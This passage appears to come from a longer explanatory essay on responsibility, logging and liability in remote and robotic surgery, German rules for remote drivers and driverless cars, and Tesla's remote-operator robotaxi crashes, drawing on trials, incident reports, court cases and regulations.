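The computer handles every hand position, motor command and pedal press, so it could log each step from the surgeon's hand to the instrument. It also produces fault codes. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected such codes from US incident reports, but found that many of the reports lacked the detail needed to establish a cause, and called for better logging. A remote operation needs further records because the picture may reach the surgeon late or with frames missing.

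### Long-distance operations since 2001

In 2001, Jacques Marescaux and two other surgeons in a New York telecommunications office used a robot called ZEUS to free the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. The signals travelled more than 14,000 km round trip over a reserved fibre-optic connection. The delay between a movement of the surgeon's hand and its appearance on the monitor stayed at 155 ms, about half of it from the network and most of the rest from video processing. The team had estimated beforehand that a surgeon could work safely with a delay of up to 300 ms. The operation took 54 minutes, no data packets were lost, and the patient went home after 48 hours.

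The New York surgeons shared the operation with the team in Strasbourg, which placed the instruments, applied the clips and took out the gallbladder. The two teams coordinated by telephone when using the electric current that seals blood vessels. If the current had burned the wrong tissue, an investigator would have needed a recording of the call as well as the robot's data.

For many years, few surgeons followed. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* mentions that in 2003 Anvari and colleagues reported 21 operations between two Canadian hospitals, with delays of 135 to 140 ms. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* attributes the slow uptake to unreliable networks, cost, lack of training, imprecise robots and worries about cybersecurity.

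Remote surgery is now much more common. According to MedTech Dive, surgeons have performed more than 150 remote operations with the SSi Mantra, an Indian robot authorised for telesurgery in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. Digi.no's *Kirurg opererte pasient 240 mil unna* (2026) reported that a Chinese robot had received the marking that allows its sale throughout the EU, and described an operation over 2,400 km by 5G. On 14 June 2025 Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, operated on a patient in Angola, with a surgical team at the bedside, according to the hospital group AdventHealth. On 25 October 2026 Patel removed the prostate of a 66-year-old man 35 miles away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) described this as the first such operation between two US hospitals.

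Distance predicts delay poorly. *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery* describes two trials over 5G in which the shorter route had the longer delay. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* reports an operation in which the delay was moderate on average but peaked far higher. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a hysterectomy performed between two Belgian hospitals over a standard network connection.

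| Operation | Distance between surgeon and patient | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder, New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | About 6,200 km | 155 ms, hand to monitor |
| Stomach, 5G trial | 15 km | 226 ms in total |
| Gallbladder, 5G trial | 70 km | 43 ms on average |
| Prostate, 5G | 52 km | 140 ms on average, 464 ms at its peak |
| Hysterectomy, Belgium | 20 km | 20 ms on average |

Some of these figures cover the whole loop and others may cover only the network, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The peak of 464 ms matters most for safety. It exceeds the limit the Strasbourg team had set, although the average was less than half that limit. The operation went well, but if an instrument had slipped at that moment, a record of the average delay would not have helped an investigator.

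### The randomised trial

All these operations are single cases or small series without a comparison group. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial. The trial assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery to remove the prostate or part of a kidney. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away and worked over dedicated lines. Average round-trip network delays ranged from 20 to 48 ms, and the system lost at most 1.5 video frames per operation on average.

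The main endpoint was a successful operation, in which the surgeon followed the planned steps without obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, without switching to another method and without a postponement because of a faulty system. A switch from remote to local control counted as a failure. The researchers asked whether the success rate of remote surgery was lower by more than 10 percentage points, a margin they had chosen in advance.

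All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The single failure happened before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, when equipment crushed a cable and the hospital had to postpone the operation. Nine patients had withdrawn before surgery. The researchers estimated their outcomes statistically and put the difference in success rates at 2 percentage points in favour of remote surgery, with a plausible range from 3 points worse to 15 points better, so remote surgery met the test. Complications, blood loss and early recovery did not differ significantly either.

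This is good evidence that remote surgery can work, but weak evidence about rare failures. If the true failure rate were 9%, a run of 32 successes would occur about one time in twenty. The conditions were also favourable. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and the trial excluded patients with a body mass index (BMI) above 30. The surgical teams judged success themselves, using criteria set beforehand, and the researchers' affiliations include the robot's maker. Remote surgeons rated their workload lower than local surgeons did, at 29 against 48 on a standard scale, but Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the surgeons knew which method they were using.

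The trial's records were better than those of most operations. Software monitored network delay, display delay and lost frames, the teams noted malfunctions, and the researchers used surgical video so that judgements of success could be traced. An outsider could use these records to check whether a bad cut followed a problem with the picture.

### When the link fails

A driverless car that loses its connection can usually stop where it does little harm. A surgical robot can also stop, but a patient with a cut artery will keep bleeding. In remote surgery, the equivalent of a minimal risk condition therefore has to include a person who can finish the operation.

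In the Chinese trial, this person was a surgeon at a second console in the patient's operating room, who could take control of the same robot. In Strasbourg, two surgeons stood by to stop the robot, CancerNetwork reported. In Florida, the surgeon Marcio Moschovas was with the patient while Patel operated from the other hospital. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) reports that the study is testing how alarms and fallback procedures perform during the operation, and that AdventHealth lists a takeover by the local team among the added risks.

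Takeovers by the local surgeon are worth testing because no remote operation in the Chinese trial needed one, so the trial could not show how well they work. A local surgeon who takes over during heavy bleeding has to understand within seconds what the remote surgeon was doing, where the instruments are and what has gone wrong. In the Belgian operation, the remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual, and the stand-by surgeon's presence helped. The team also reported poor sound quality, which they considered a minor issue, but it would be a serious problem if the remote surgeon had to explain an injury while handing over.

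The takeover also complicates accountability. If a vessel tears just before the switch and the local surgeon fails to close it, both surgeons have contributed to the harm. Assigning responsibility then requires a record of the handover and a prior agreement between the surgeons on who may order the switch.

The need for a capable local surgeon also limits how much remote surgery can improve access to care. A small hospital can use it to bring in a specialist for a difficult operation, but a hospital with no surgeon cannot use it safely.

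### Fourteen years of incident reports

The largest collection of incidents comes from ordinary robotic surgery, in which the surgeon usually sits near the patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over the same period.

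These figures give about 0.6 reports per 100 procedures, which Alemzadeh and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The true rate is unknown because many incidents go unreported. Hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, more than six times the rate in the FDA's database. The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while the number of procedures rose tenfold. This does not show that the robots became more dangerous, because the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and press coverage drew attention to the robots in 2013.

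The reports also don't establish who was at fault. A death report means only that someone suspected the device was connected to the death. Of the 86 death reports up to 2012, half cited the inherent risks of surgery, 7% cited a mistake by the surgeon or staff, and 31% gave no usable cause. Of 410 injury reports, 62% involved a malfunction and 7% involved a mistake by the surgeon or staff. But manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports in the study, and the database is for device problems, so surgeons' errors are less likely to appear in it.

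One category covers 1,078 reports of unintended operation, with 52 injuries and two deaths. It combines movements that the surgeon had not commanded with instruments that would not work or that the system did not recognise, so the total is not a count of robots that moved by themselves.

Many accidents have several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The team lacked adequate training for such faults, and the surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of switching to another surgical method. The procedure became very long and the patient was injured. An inquiry that considered only the surgeon and the machine would overlook the people responsible for the training.

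Newer figures cover narrower fields. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in US reports from 2017 to 2021 on hip-replacement robots. Hardware failures during surgery made up 56% of them. These robots do a different job from the da Vinci, and the reports have the same weaknesses as the older ones.

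Court cases suggest the opposite pattern. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021 and concluded that most claims concerned human error, not malfunction. The two sources differ because device reports collect faults in machines, while malpractice suits accuse doctors and hospitals of negligence. In one of the cases, a robot arm cut a patient's liver in what the paper describes as a spontaneous movement. The patient's side alleged both malfunction and improper use, and the case settled for $700,000, leaving the cause undecided.

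### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

A surgeon's control over the instruments does not make the surgeon the only person accountable for an operation. The Washington Supreme Court considered the accountability of other parties in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a case about a 2008 operation. Justice Owens wrote the majority opinion.

The surgeon Scott Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 open prostate operations but only two with the da Vinci, both supervised, when Harrison Medical Center allowed him to use the robot unsupervised. Other hospitals in the state required three or four supervised operations, and experts testified that surgeons became confident with the robot only after 150 to 250. Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases, to choose patients with a BMI below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Bildsten's first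 unsupervised operation with the robot was on Fred Taylor, who had a BMI of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply.

During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery and another surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor suffered serious complications and died about four years later. Taylor had sued Bildsten, Bildsten's practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All except Intuitive settled. The trial judge left the jury to decide whether Intuitive's warnings had been adequate and dismissed the other claims against the company, including one for a defective product. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

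The Supreme Court had to decide whether Intuitive also owed a warning to the hospital. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who tells them what they need to know. Intuitive argued that warning the doctor also met any duty to warn the hospital. The majority disagreed, because a doctor has no duty to pass the manufacturer's warnings to the hospital. The hospital had bought the robot and decided who could use it, so it needed to know the risks when setting its requirements for surgeons. Owens compared this with aircraft, where both the airline and the pilots need a manual.

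The court set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial. It also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so the jury would not have to find that Intuitive had been careless. Intuitive could still win, because the majority allowed the jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that cuts off the manufacturer's liability.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive should have warned the hospital, but dissented on who could sue over it. Madsen thought the company owed that duty to the hospital, and that Taylor's widow could not claim damages for its breach, particularly after settling with the hospital. This is a serious objection. The majority's best reply is that the hospital needs the warning to protect patients, so a patient is the person most likely to suffer if the hospital doesn't get it.

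Manufacturers' lawyers criticized the ruling. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called it a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considered it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. The ruling is therefore not a general rule of US law, but it shows how responsibility can be divided.

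The important decisions in the case came before the operation, when Intuitive chose whom to warn, the hospital chose how much supervised practice to require, and Bildsten chose the patient. The case never depended on who had moved the instrument. A perfect log of Bildsten's hand movements would have shown how the tear happened, but not whether he should have used a robot to operate on Taylor.

Juries can also divide the blame by percentage. Keenan and colleagues report a case in which doctors missed a bowel leak in a robotic hysterectomy and the patient died. A US jury assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. The damages came to $1.2 million.

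### The network provider and the second country

Remote surgery involves a network provider, which none of the parties in Taylor had to consider. The provider may promise a certain speed and reliability, but even a connection that works 99.99% of the time, the figure Marescaux and colleagues gave for the Strasbourg network, can be down for about 53 minutes a year, nearly the length of the gallbladder operation. If an outage during surgery harms the patient, the provider may still have kept its contract. The hospital then has to answer for whether it had a second line and a local surgeon ready.

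Marescaux and colleagues asked in 2002 whether a surgeon should be liable for errors caused by transmission delays or equipment failure. It is reasonable to hold a surgeon responsible for continuing to operate after a warning that the delay has grown. The surgeon is no more to blame for a sudden freeze than the delivery robot's operator was for the worn cable, unless the surgeon had accepted a connection known to be poor.

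When surgeon and patient are in different countries, it may be unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction and whose rules apply. The surgeon may need a licence where the patient is. Marescaux and colleagues also asked whether the patient should give special consent to remote surgery and who should be responsible for obtaining it. They proposed an international committee to settle such matters.

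Approval by a regulator does not resolve these questions. Patel operated on patients in Angola and Florida under an FDA exemption that lets researchers study a device in people. As EconoTimes points out, the exemption does not mean that the FDA has approved the robot for remote surgery. It also does not determine whether a patient in Angola could sue a surgeon in Florida, or whether a Florida hospital would have to give its console records to an Angolan court. The parties would have to settle as much of this as they can by contract before the operation.

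### Whether the command came from the surgeon

The case for human control depends on the robot carrying out its operator's commands. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington showed that an outsider could interfere with the commands sent to a remotely operated surgical research robot. They did this in a laboratory, without a patient, and the robot's connection lacked protections that a clinical system should have.

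The result matters for traceability because the robot's log may record an instruction to move left, but that alone does not prove that the surgeon gave it. An investigator also needs a separate record from the surgeon's console and a way to check that neither record has changed. Without these, the surgeon could be blamed for a movement that someone else ordered. If the two records disagree, the cause might be an attack, a software fault or data corrupted in transit. The ongoing Florida study covers cybersecurity, among other topics.

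### Surgery without a surgeon at the controls

An autonomous surgical robot needs no remote command link, but no person chooses each movement. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere published the best-known experiment, *SRT-H*, in 2025. The robot learned from recordings of people performing the same surgical steps. One model processes the camera images and produces a short instruction in words, such as to grip the duct. Another turns the instruction into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first model can produce a correction.

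The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It completed all eight without human help, gripping, clipping and cutting the duct and artery in a sequence of 17 steps. These steps are only one part of a gallbladder removal, and dead tissue does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Eight successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate, because a robot that fails 31% of the time would still succeed every time in about one of every twenty runs of eight.

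Later researchers have also given learning robots a smaller role, assisting a human surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated robots that manage the thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that such help is a feasible goal. The surgeon still handles the needle but has to anticipate what the robot will do with the thread.

The written instructions in *SRT-H* could make an error easier to trace. If the log shows an order to clip the artery but the robot clipped the duct, the fault probably lies in the movement. If the order names the wrong structure, the planning went wrong. In both cases, the log doesn't show why the model made the mistake, whereas an investigator can at least ask a surgeon why they made one.

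If an autonomous surgical robot injured a patient, its maker would answer for the software and the warnings, and the hospital for deciding to use it. A supervising surgeon would answer for choosing the patient and for failing to step in when there was time. The maker could no longer blame a bad cut on the surgeon's technique, but it could still blame the choice of patient, as Intuitive did in Fred Taylor's case, because a doctor would still have to decide that the patient was suitable before the robot operated.

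## Germany's rules for remote drivers and for driverless cars

Germany has tried to settle in advance who has which legal duties when a car has nobody in the driver's seat. A regulation on remote driving, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung (StVFernLV), took effect on 1 December 2025. A 2021 law covers cars that drive themselves in approved areas. Both provide for a person in a control centre, but that person counts as the driver only under the remote-driving regulation.

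### The remote driver and the control station

*Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) makes a remote driver the car's driver for as long as they control the car or have to control it. An operator who walks away from the desk during a trip remains the driver because they still have to control the car.

A remote driver must be at least 21, have held a licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break, have no more than three penalty points, and be an employee of the car's keeper. The keeper (*Halter*) is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense, usually its owner. The driver and the control station must both be in Germany.

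The keeper trains the driver in subjects such as latency, video faults, motion sickness and the handover of control. The regulation requires the driver to attend this training but not to pass a state examination. The keeper must also check the driver's performance regularly, on the road or in a simulator. The company that needs drivers therefore judges whether they are good enough, much as the hospital judged whether Bildsten could operate unsupervised.

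A remote driver may control only one vehicle at a time. For cars and vans, the control station must show a forward view at least 210 degrees wide. It also plays the sounds around the vehicle, which the driver cannot switch off. Drivers log in with a personal key and take a breath test before work. The station checks throughout the trip that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the car must stop. If the driver's attention lapses, the driver gets a warning, and the car stops if the driver does not respond.

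### What happens when the link gets worse

The video and command delays may total at most 200 ms, unless the keeper takes extra precautions. This limit is stricter than the often-quoted 300 ms and hard to meet over 4G, where the video delay of the Munich software alone could reach 200 ms.

A slower link does not end the trip. The driver gets a warning and has to slow down to a speed that the system calculates:

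adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 s ÷ measured latency

At 50 km/h a car covers 2.8 m in 0.2 s. If the latency rises to 0.25 s, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h so that the car still covers 2.8 m during the delay. If the latency is still 0.25 s at 40 km/h, the system repeats the calculation from that speed and arrives at 32 km/h, then about 26 km/h. If the connection stays poor, the car therefore keeps slowing until it is barely moving.

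The German formula is stricter than stopping distance alone would justify. In the earlier example of a 0.3 s delay at 30 mph, slowing to 27 mph was enough, but the formula gives 20 mph in its first step. The extra caution is reasonable because delay also makes steering corrections grow. However, the regulation relies on the driver to slow down and does not require the car to enforce the lower speed. The car must not exceed 80 km/h at any latency.

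If an essential data connection is lost or a system needed for driving fails, the car must detect this and reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without endangering others. The software that drives the car for the few seconds this takes does not have to meet the legal standard for automated driving. The car also needs a separate emergency braking system and, on motorways, a lane-keeping system. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and removed the cause of the stop.

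### Approved areas, stored data and the length of the trial

Each car needs an operating permit from the federal motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), and a state authority has to approve the area where it will drive. The keeper's application must show schools, level crossings, danger spots and mobile coverage, among other things. The authority has to check whether remote driving is suitable in tunnels and in narrow streets between tall buildings.

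According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the keeper must store the car's position, speed and acceleration, the commands sent to it, any emergency braking and the name on the driver's security certificate. For a crash, a near miss or a lost connection, the record covers the ten seconds before and after the event, and the KBA must receive it immediately. Latency records cover the whole trip. The police can demand the data they need, and so can anyone making or defending a claim after a crash.

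The list of records is otherwise thorough, but it leaves out the picture on the driver's screen, which is a serious gap. An investigator can find out what commands the driver gave and how delayed the picture was, but not what the picture showed.

The regulation expires on 30 November 2030. Keepers must commission independent research on how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers, with yearly interim reports and a final report 36 months after the car is registered. For any car registered after November 2027, the final report will come too late to inform a decision on whether to extend the rules.

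### The technical supervisor of a driverless car

The 2021 law is now part of the Road Traffic Act, whose current text the government publishes as Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The government introduced its bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation. The car must perform the whole driving task in its approved area without a driver or constant supervision.

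A technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or switch off the autonomous driving function, but does not drive. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. Because that would break a traffic rule, the car stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. If the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the car carries it out by itself. In other situations that the car cannot manage alone, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre. The car must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger people. In SAE International's terms, the supervisor is a remote assistant who can also order a stop.

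Most of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the car. The supervisor must switch off the driving function when the car indicates that this is necessary, and contact the passengers when the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition. If the car misjudges its situation and sends no signal, the supervisor may not have breached any duty, even though the car is heading for a crash. Koopman warned of this danger in remote assistance generally. The act also sets no limit on how many cars one person may supervise.

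The following table compares the main duties under the two sets of rules.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Remote driver | Drive one vehicle at a time; obey traffic law and limits on driving hours; carry no dangerous goods; report penalty points or loss of licence to the keeper |
| Technical supervisor | Assess and release manoeuvres; switch off the driving function when the car signals the need; respond to fault signals; contact passengers after a stop |
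| Keeper of a remotely driven car | Employ, train and check drivers; inspect the car daily and maintain it; store data; commission research |
| Keeper of a driverless car | Maintain the driving systems; make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks; store data |
| Maker of remote-driving equipment | Write safety, security and data-protection plans; supply repair instructions; make data storage possible |
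| Maker of a driverless car | Declare that the car meets the legal requirements; assess risks; protect the car from attack throughout its life; offer training; report tampering |

### One crash under both sets of rules

A remotely driven car is travelling at 30 km/h with a latency of 0.2 s. As the driver begins to steer around a parked van, the picture on the screen freezes for a second. Just before it resumes, the picture is 1.2 s old, and the car has travelled 10 m since the camera took it. The emergency brakes engage too late and the car hits the van, but nobody is hurt.

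For a latency of 1.2 s, the speed formula gives 5 km/h. No driver could react to a warning and brake to that speed within a second, so only the car could have responded in time. The regulation does not state how long the picture must be missing before the connection counts as broken, so the equipment's maker has to choose a threshold and may have to defend it after the crash.

The van's owner can claim directly from the car's liability insurer, which pays first. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the car's keeper is liable without fault. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include technical defects, so the van's owner does not need to know why the picture froze. The van's owner may also sue the remote driver, because the law presumes that a driver was at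 fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The car's insurance must also cover the remote driver's liability.

This presumption applies only to compensation. To fine the driver, an authority would have to prove carelessness, for example by showing that the driver ignored earlier latency warnings. German criminal law does not punish careless damage to property. If the car had injured a pedestrian, prosecutors could investigate the driver for negligent injury, and perhaps a manager who knew that the video often froze. German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, but authorities can fine it for certain breaches by its managers. The remote-driving regulation sets no fines of its own, so the authorities enforce it mainly by suspending or revoking permits.

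After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever caused the freeze. It can claim from the equipment's maker under product liability law if the display software was defective. If the mobile network failed, the outcome depends largely on the keeper's contract with the provider. The insurer normally cannot recover from the driver, because the policy covers the driver too. If the keeper has to bear part of the loss, German labour law limits how much an employed driver must repay, and a driver who was only slightly careless repays nothing.

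A driverless car steers by its own sensors, so a frozen picture in the control centre would not cause this crash. The freeze would matter only if the van blocked the lane. Suppose the car then stops and proposes to cross a solid line to pass it. The supervisor's picture freezes, somebody opens the van's rear door, and the supervisor approves the manoeuvre based on the old picture. The car fails to detect the door and hits it.

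The keeper's insurer again pays first. The owner can also sue the supervisor but has to prove negligence, because the presumption against drivers does not apply. The supervisor may release a manoeuvre only if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre is safe. A supervisor who ignored a warning about the frozen picture has probably broken this duty, but one whose picture looked live probably has not. Nobody can be fined as the car's driver, though prosecutors could still investigate the supervisor if the car had injured somebody. The insurer's best chance of recovering its money is a claim against the carmaker, since the car should have detected the open door.

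| Party | What they have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Van's owner, against the insurer | The car in operation damaged the van, and the cost | Photographs, witnesses, repair bill |
| Remote driver, in defence | They took due care | Latency record, commands, a recording of the screen if one exists |
| Authority, against the remote driver | The driver was careless | The same records, earlier warnings |
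| Van's owner, against the technical supervisor | The supervisor negligently released the manoeuvre | Time of release, data and picture available at that time |
| Insurer, against a maker | A defect caused the crash | Fault codes, software version, sensor data, expert tests |

A remote driver would benefit most from a recording of the screen, which the regulation does not require. The latency record might not be enough, because software that measures latency only when a new frame arrives may record a freeze as a gap in the data rather than a high value. The keeper also holds most of the evidence and may prefer to blame the driver rather than its own equipment. The driver's right to demand data for a defence is therefore important, but it covers only what the keeper had to store.

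### Britain and California

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the British government on law reform, addressed the frozen picture more directly in its 2023 advice on remote driving. It recommended that remote drivers should not be prosecuted for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection. The company running the service should face sanctions instead, and victims should receive compensation without having to prove fault. German law reaches a similar result for the van's owner through the keeper's liability, but the driver has to rely on the general negligence rules.

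The Commission also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would find it hard to enforce the law against a driver in another country. Germany's requirement that the driver and the station be in Germany has the same effect, and it avoids the disputes over jurisdiction that remote surgery across borders can raise.

Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for approving self-driving vehicles and licensing operators of those without a user in charge. It did not create the separate licensing system for remote driving that the Commission had proposed. The government planned to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

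California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars used a single category for the two roles that Germany separates. They defined a "remote operator" as a licensed person outside the driver's seat who monitors the car, can talk to its passengers, and may or may not be able to drive it. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles drafted rules that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Under a state law passed in 2024, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance from July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice is a way to hold the manufacturer accountable when there is no driver to ticket, though it is not the same as a fine.

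### The first year and the critics

In the remote-driving regulation's first year, until the end of 2026, German authorities could also allow remotely driven vehicles under older exemptions. From 2027 the regulation takes precedence. The Berlin company Vay remotely drove a car with nobody inside through Hamburg in 2023, before the regulation existed, and opened a commercial service in Las Vegas in 2024. Its remote drivers bring a rental car to a customer, who then drives it. One remote driver can therefore serve several customers in turn without controlling two cars at once. The German data rules suit this service because the keeper has to record when a person in the car takes over the driving.

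Driverless services have also been slow to start. A commercial service needs a permit for the vehicle, an approved area, registration and a passenger transport licence, and most German projects are still trials (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced in September 2026 that it would begin test drives in Munich, and aims to offer paid rides towards the end of 2027. Kizilirmak sees the slow start as an understandable result of putting evidence of safety before rapid growth. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that studies and companies identify the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the greatest obstacle, because carmakers cannot sell enough vehicles in Germany alone. The EU limits type approval for such cars to 1,500 a year.

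The insurers' association GDV doubted that remote driving would be much use as a "bridge technology" on the way to autonomous cars, and feared that unsafe use would damage public trust in automation. It wanted remote driving to be limited to 50 km/h at first, or to start on motorways, where traffic is simpler. The ministry kept the limit at 80 km/h, but the authorities can reject unsuitable areas and require a safety driver in the car for a time, and the latency formula lowers the speed when the link is poor. The insurers have the better argument about sudden freezes, because these safeguards do little against them and a car at 80 km/h travels 22 m in a second, compared with 14 m at 50 km/h.

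The carmakers' association VDA objected to the rules and wanted looser requirements for remote drivers, approval of whole vehicle types and separate approval of control stations, according to the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's lobbying register. The final regulation still requires a permit for each car, although one application can cover identical cars. Approving stations separately would save work, but an authority has to know how a station performs with a particular car, because latency depends on both.

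In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom objects to requiring keepers and supervisors of driverless cars to submit register information that authorities could look up themselves. It also wants the duty to clear a car from the road immediately after a minimal risk stop to be interpreted practically, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. This is fair to the operators, but a driverless car has nobody on board to push it aside, so other road users depend on how quickly help arrives.

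DSLV, an association of freight companies, pointed out in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024) that the draft obliged the KBA to revoke a car's permit if a danger to life could not be ruled out. Since even a parked car poses some danger, the KBA would have had to revoke every permit at once. The final rules on approved areas avoid this problem by referring to danger beyond the ordinary risk of local traffic. The clause on the car's own permit still lacks this qualification, so a keeper cannot tell from its wording how much risk would lead the KBA to revoke the permit.

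## Tesla's remotely driven robotaxi crashes and the records they left

German law lists what the keeper of a remotely driven car must record. In the United States, outsiders learn what remote drivers do mainly from the crash reports that companies send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Tesla's reports describe five robotaxi crashes in which a person was driving remotely.

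Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in mid-2025. It used Model Y cars with an automated driving system (ADS) and a safety monitor on board, and remote staff could take control if a car got stuck. In January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors.

### Five crashes at low speed

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi stopped on the right side of an Austin street and failed to move on, so the safety monitor requested help. A remote driver took over, gradually sped up, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists a minor injury without a hospital visit. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the safety monitor.

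In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor requested help with navigation. The remote driver took control once the car had stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The crash scraped the front-left fender and tyre, according to Tesla's account, which is reproduced in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026).

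The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was getting it out, the car ran onto a grassy slope, and the operator drove it into a tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports no injuries. Tesla describes the stump as hidden, so a driver sitting in the car might have hit it too.

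Two more crashes followed in August 2026, both without passengers. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car in Dallas that had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. A remote operator moved the car forward, and it touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, a remote operator driving a car through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster hit the dumpster at about 1 mph.

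In November, industry analyst Motorhead (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that five of 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025 involved remote driving. Lambert had also found five in NHTSA's data a month earlier, when Tesla had 36 incidents on file, so the newer reports added no remote-driving crashes. Five is a minimum, because both counts include only crashes where Tesla mentioned the remote driver. The total of 43 may be slightly too high, because NHTSA warns that its data can contain more than one report on the same crash.

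In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the person took over. The report on the alley crash gives no reason for the takeover. Each time, the remote driver hit something stationary. These conditions suited the move-and-wait strategy that Ferrell described. With a delay of 0.3 s, a car at 0.4 mph travels only 5 cm farther than the screen shows, but a car wedged between a truck and an SUV may have no more than 5 cm of clearance.

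### Why Tesla lets remote staff drive

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about the remote staff who assist their self-driving cars. Tesla replied on 26 March that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. Tesla did not disclose how often they do this, and the other six companies did not disclose how often their staff intervene. Tesla also did not disclose its average or worst latency, so outsiders cannot judge whether 10 mph is a cautious limit for its connection.

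Tesla says it uses remote driving so that it can move a stuck car promptly (quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, 2026). This is a good reason, because a robotaxi that has stopped safely by its own standards may still be blocking a fire engine. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 of Waymo's cars. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews.

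Advice from a remote assistant may not be enough in such cases. If the software rejects every path past a concrete mixer because each one comes too close, the car will stay where it is no matter how many new paths a person suggests. A remote driver can accept a smaller gap than the software would, which can free a stuck car but can also lead to a scraped SUV.

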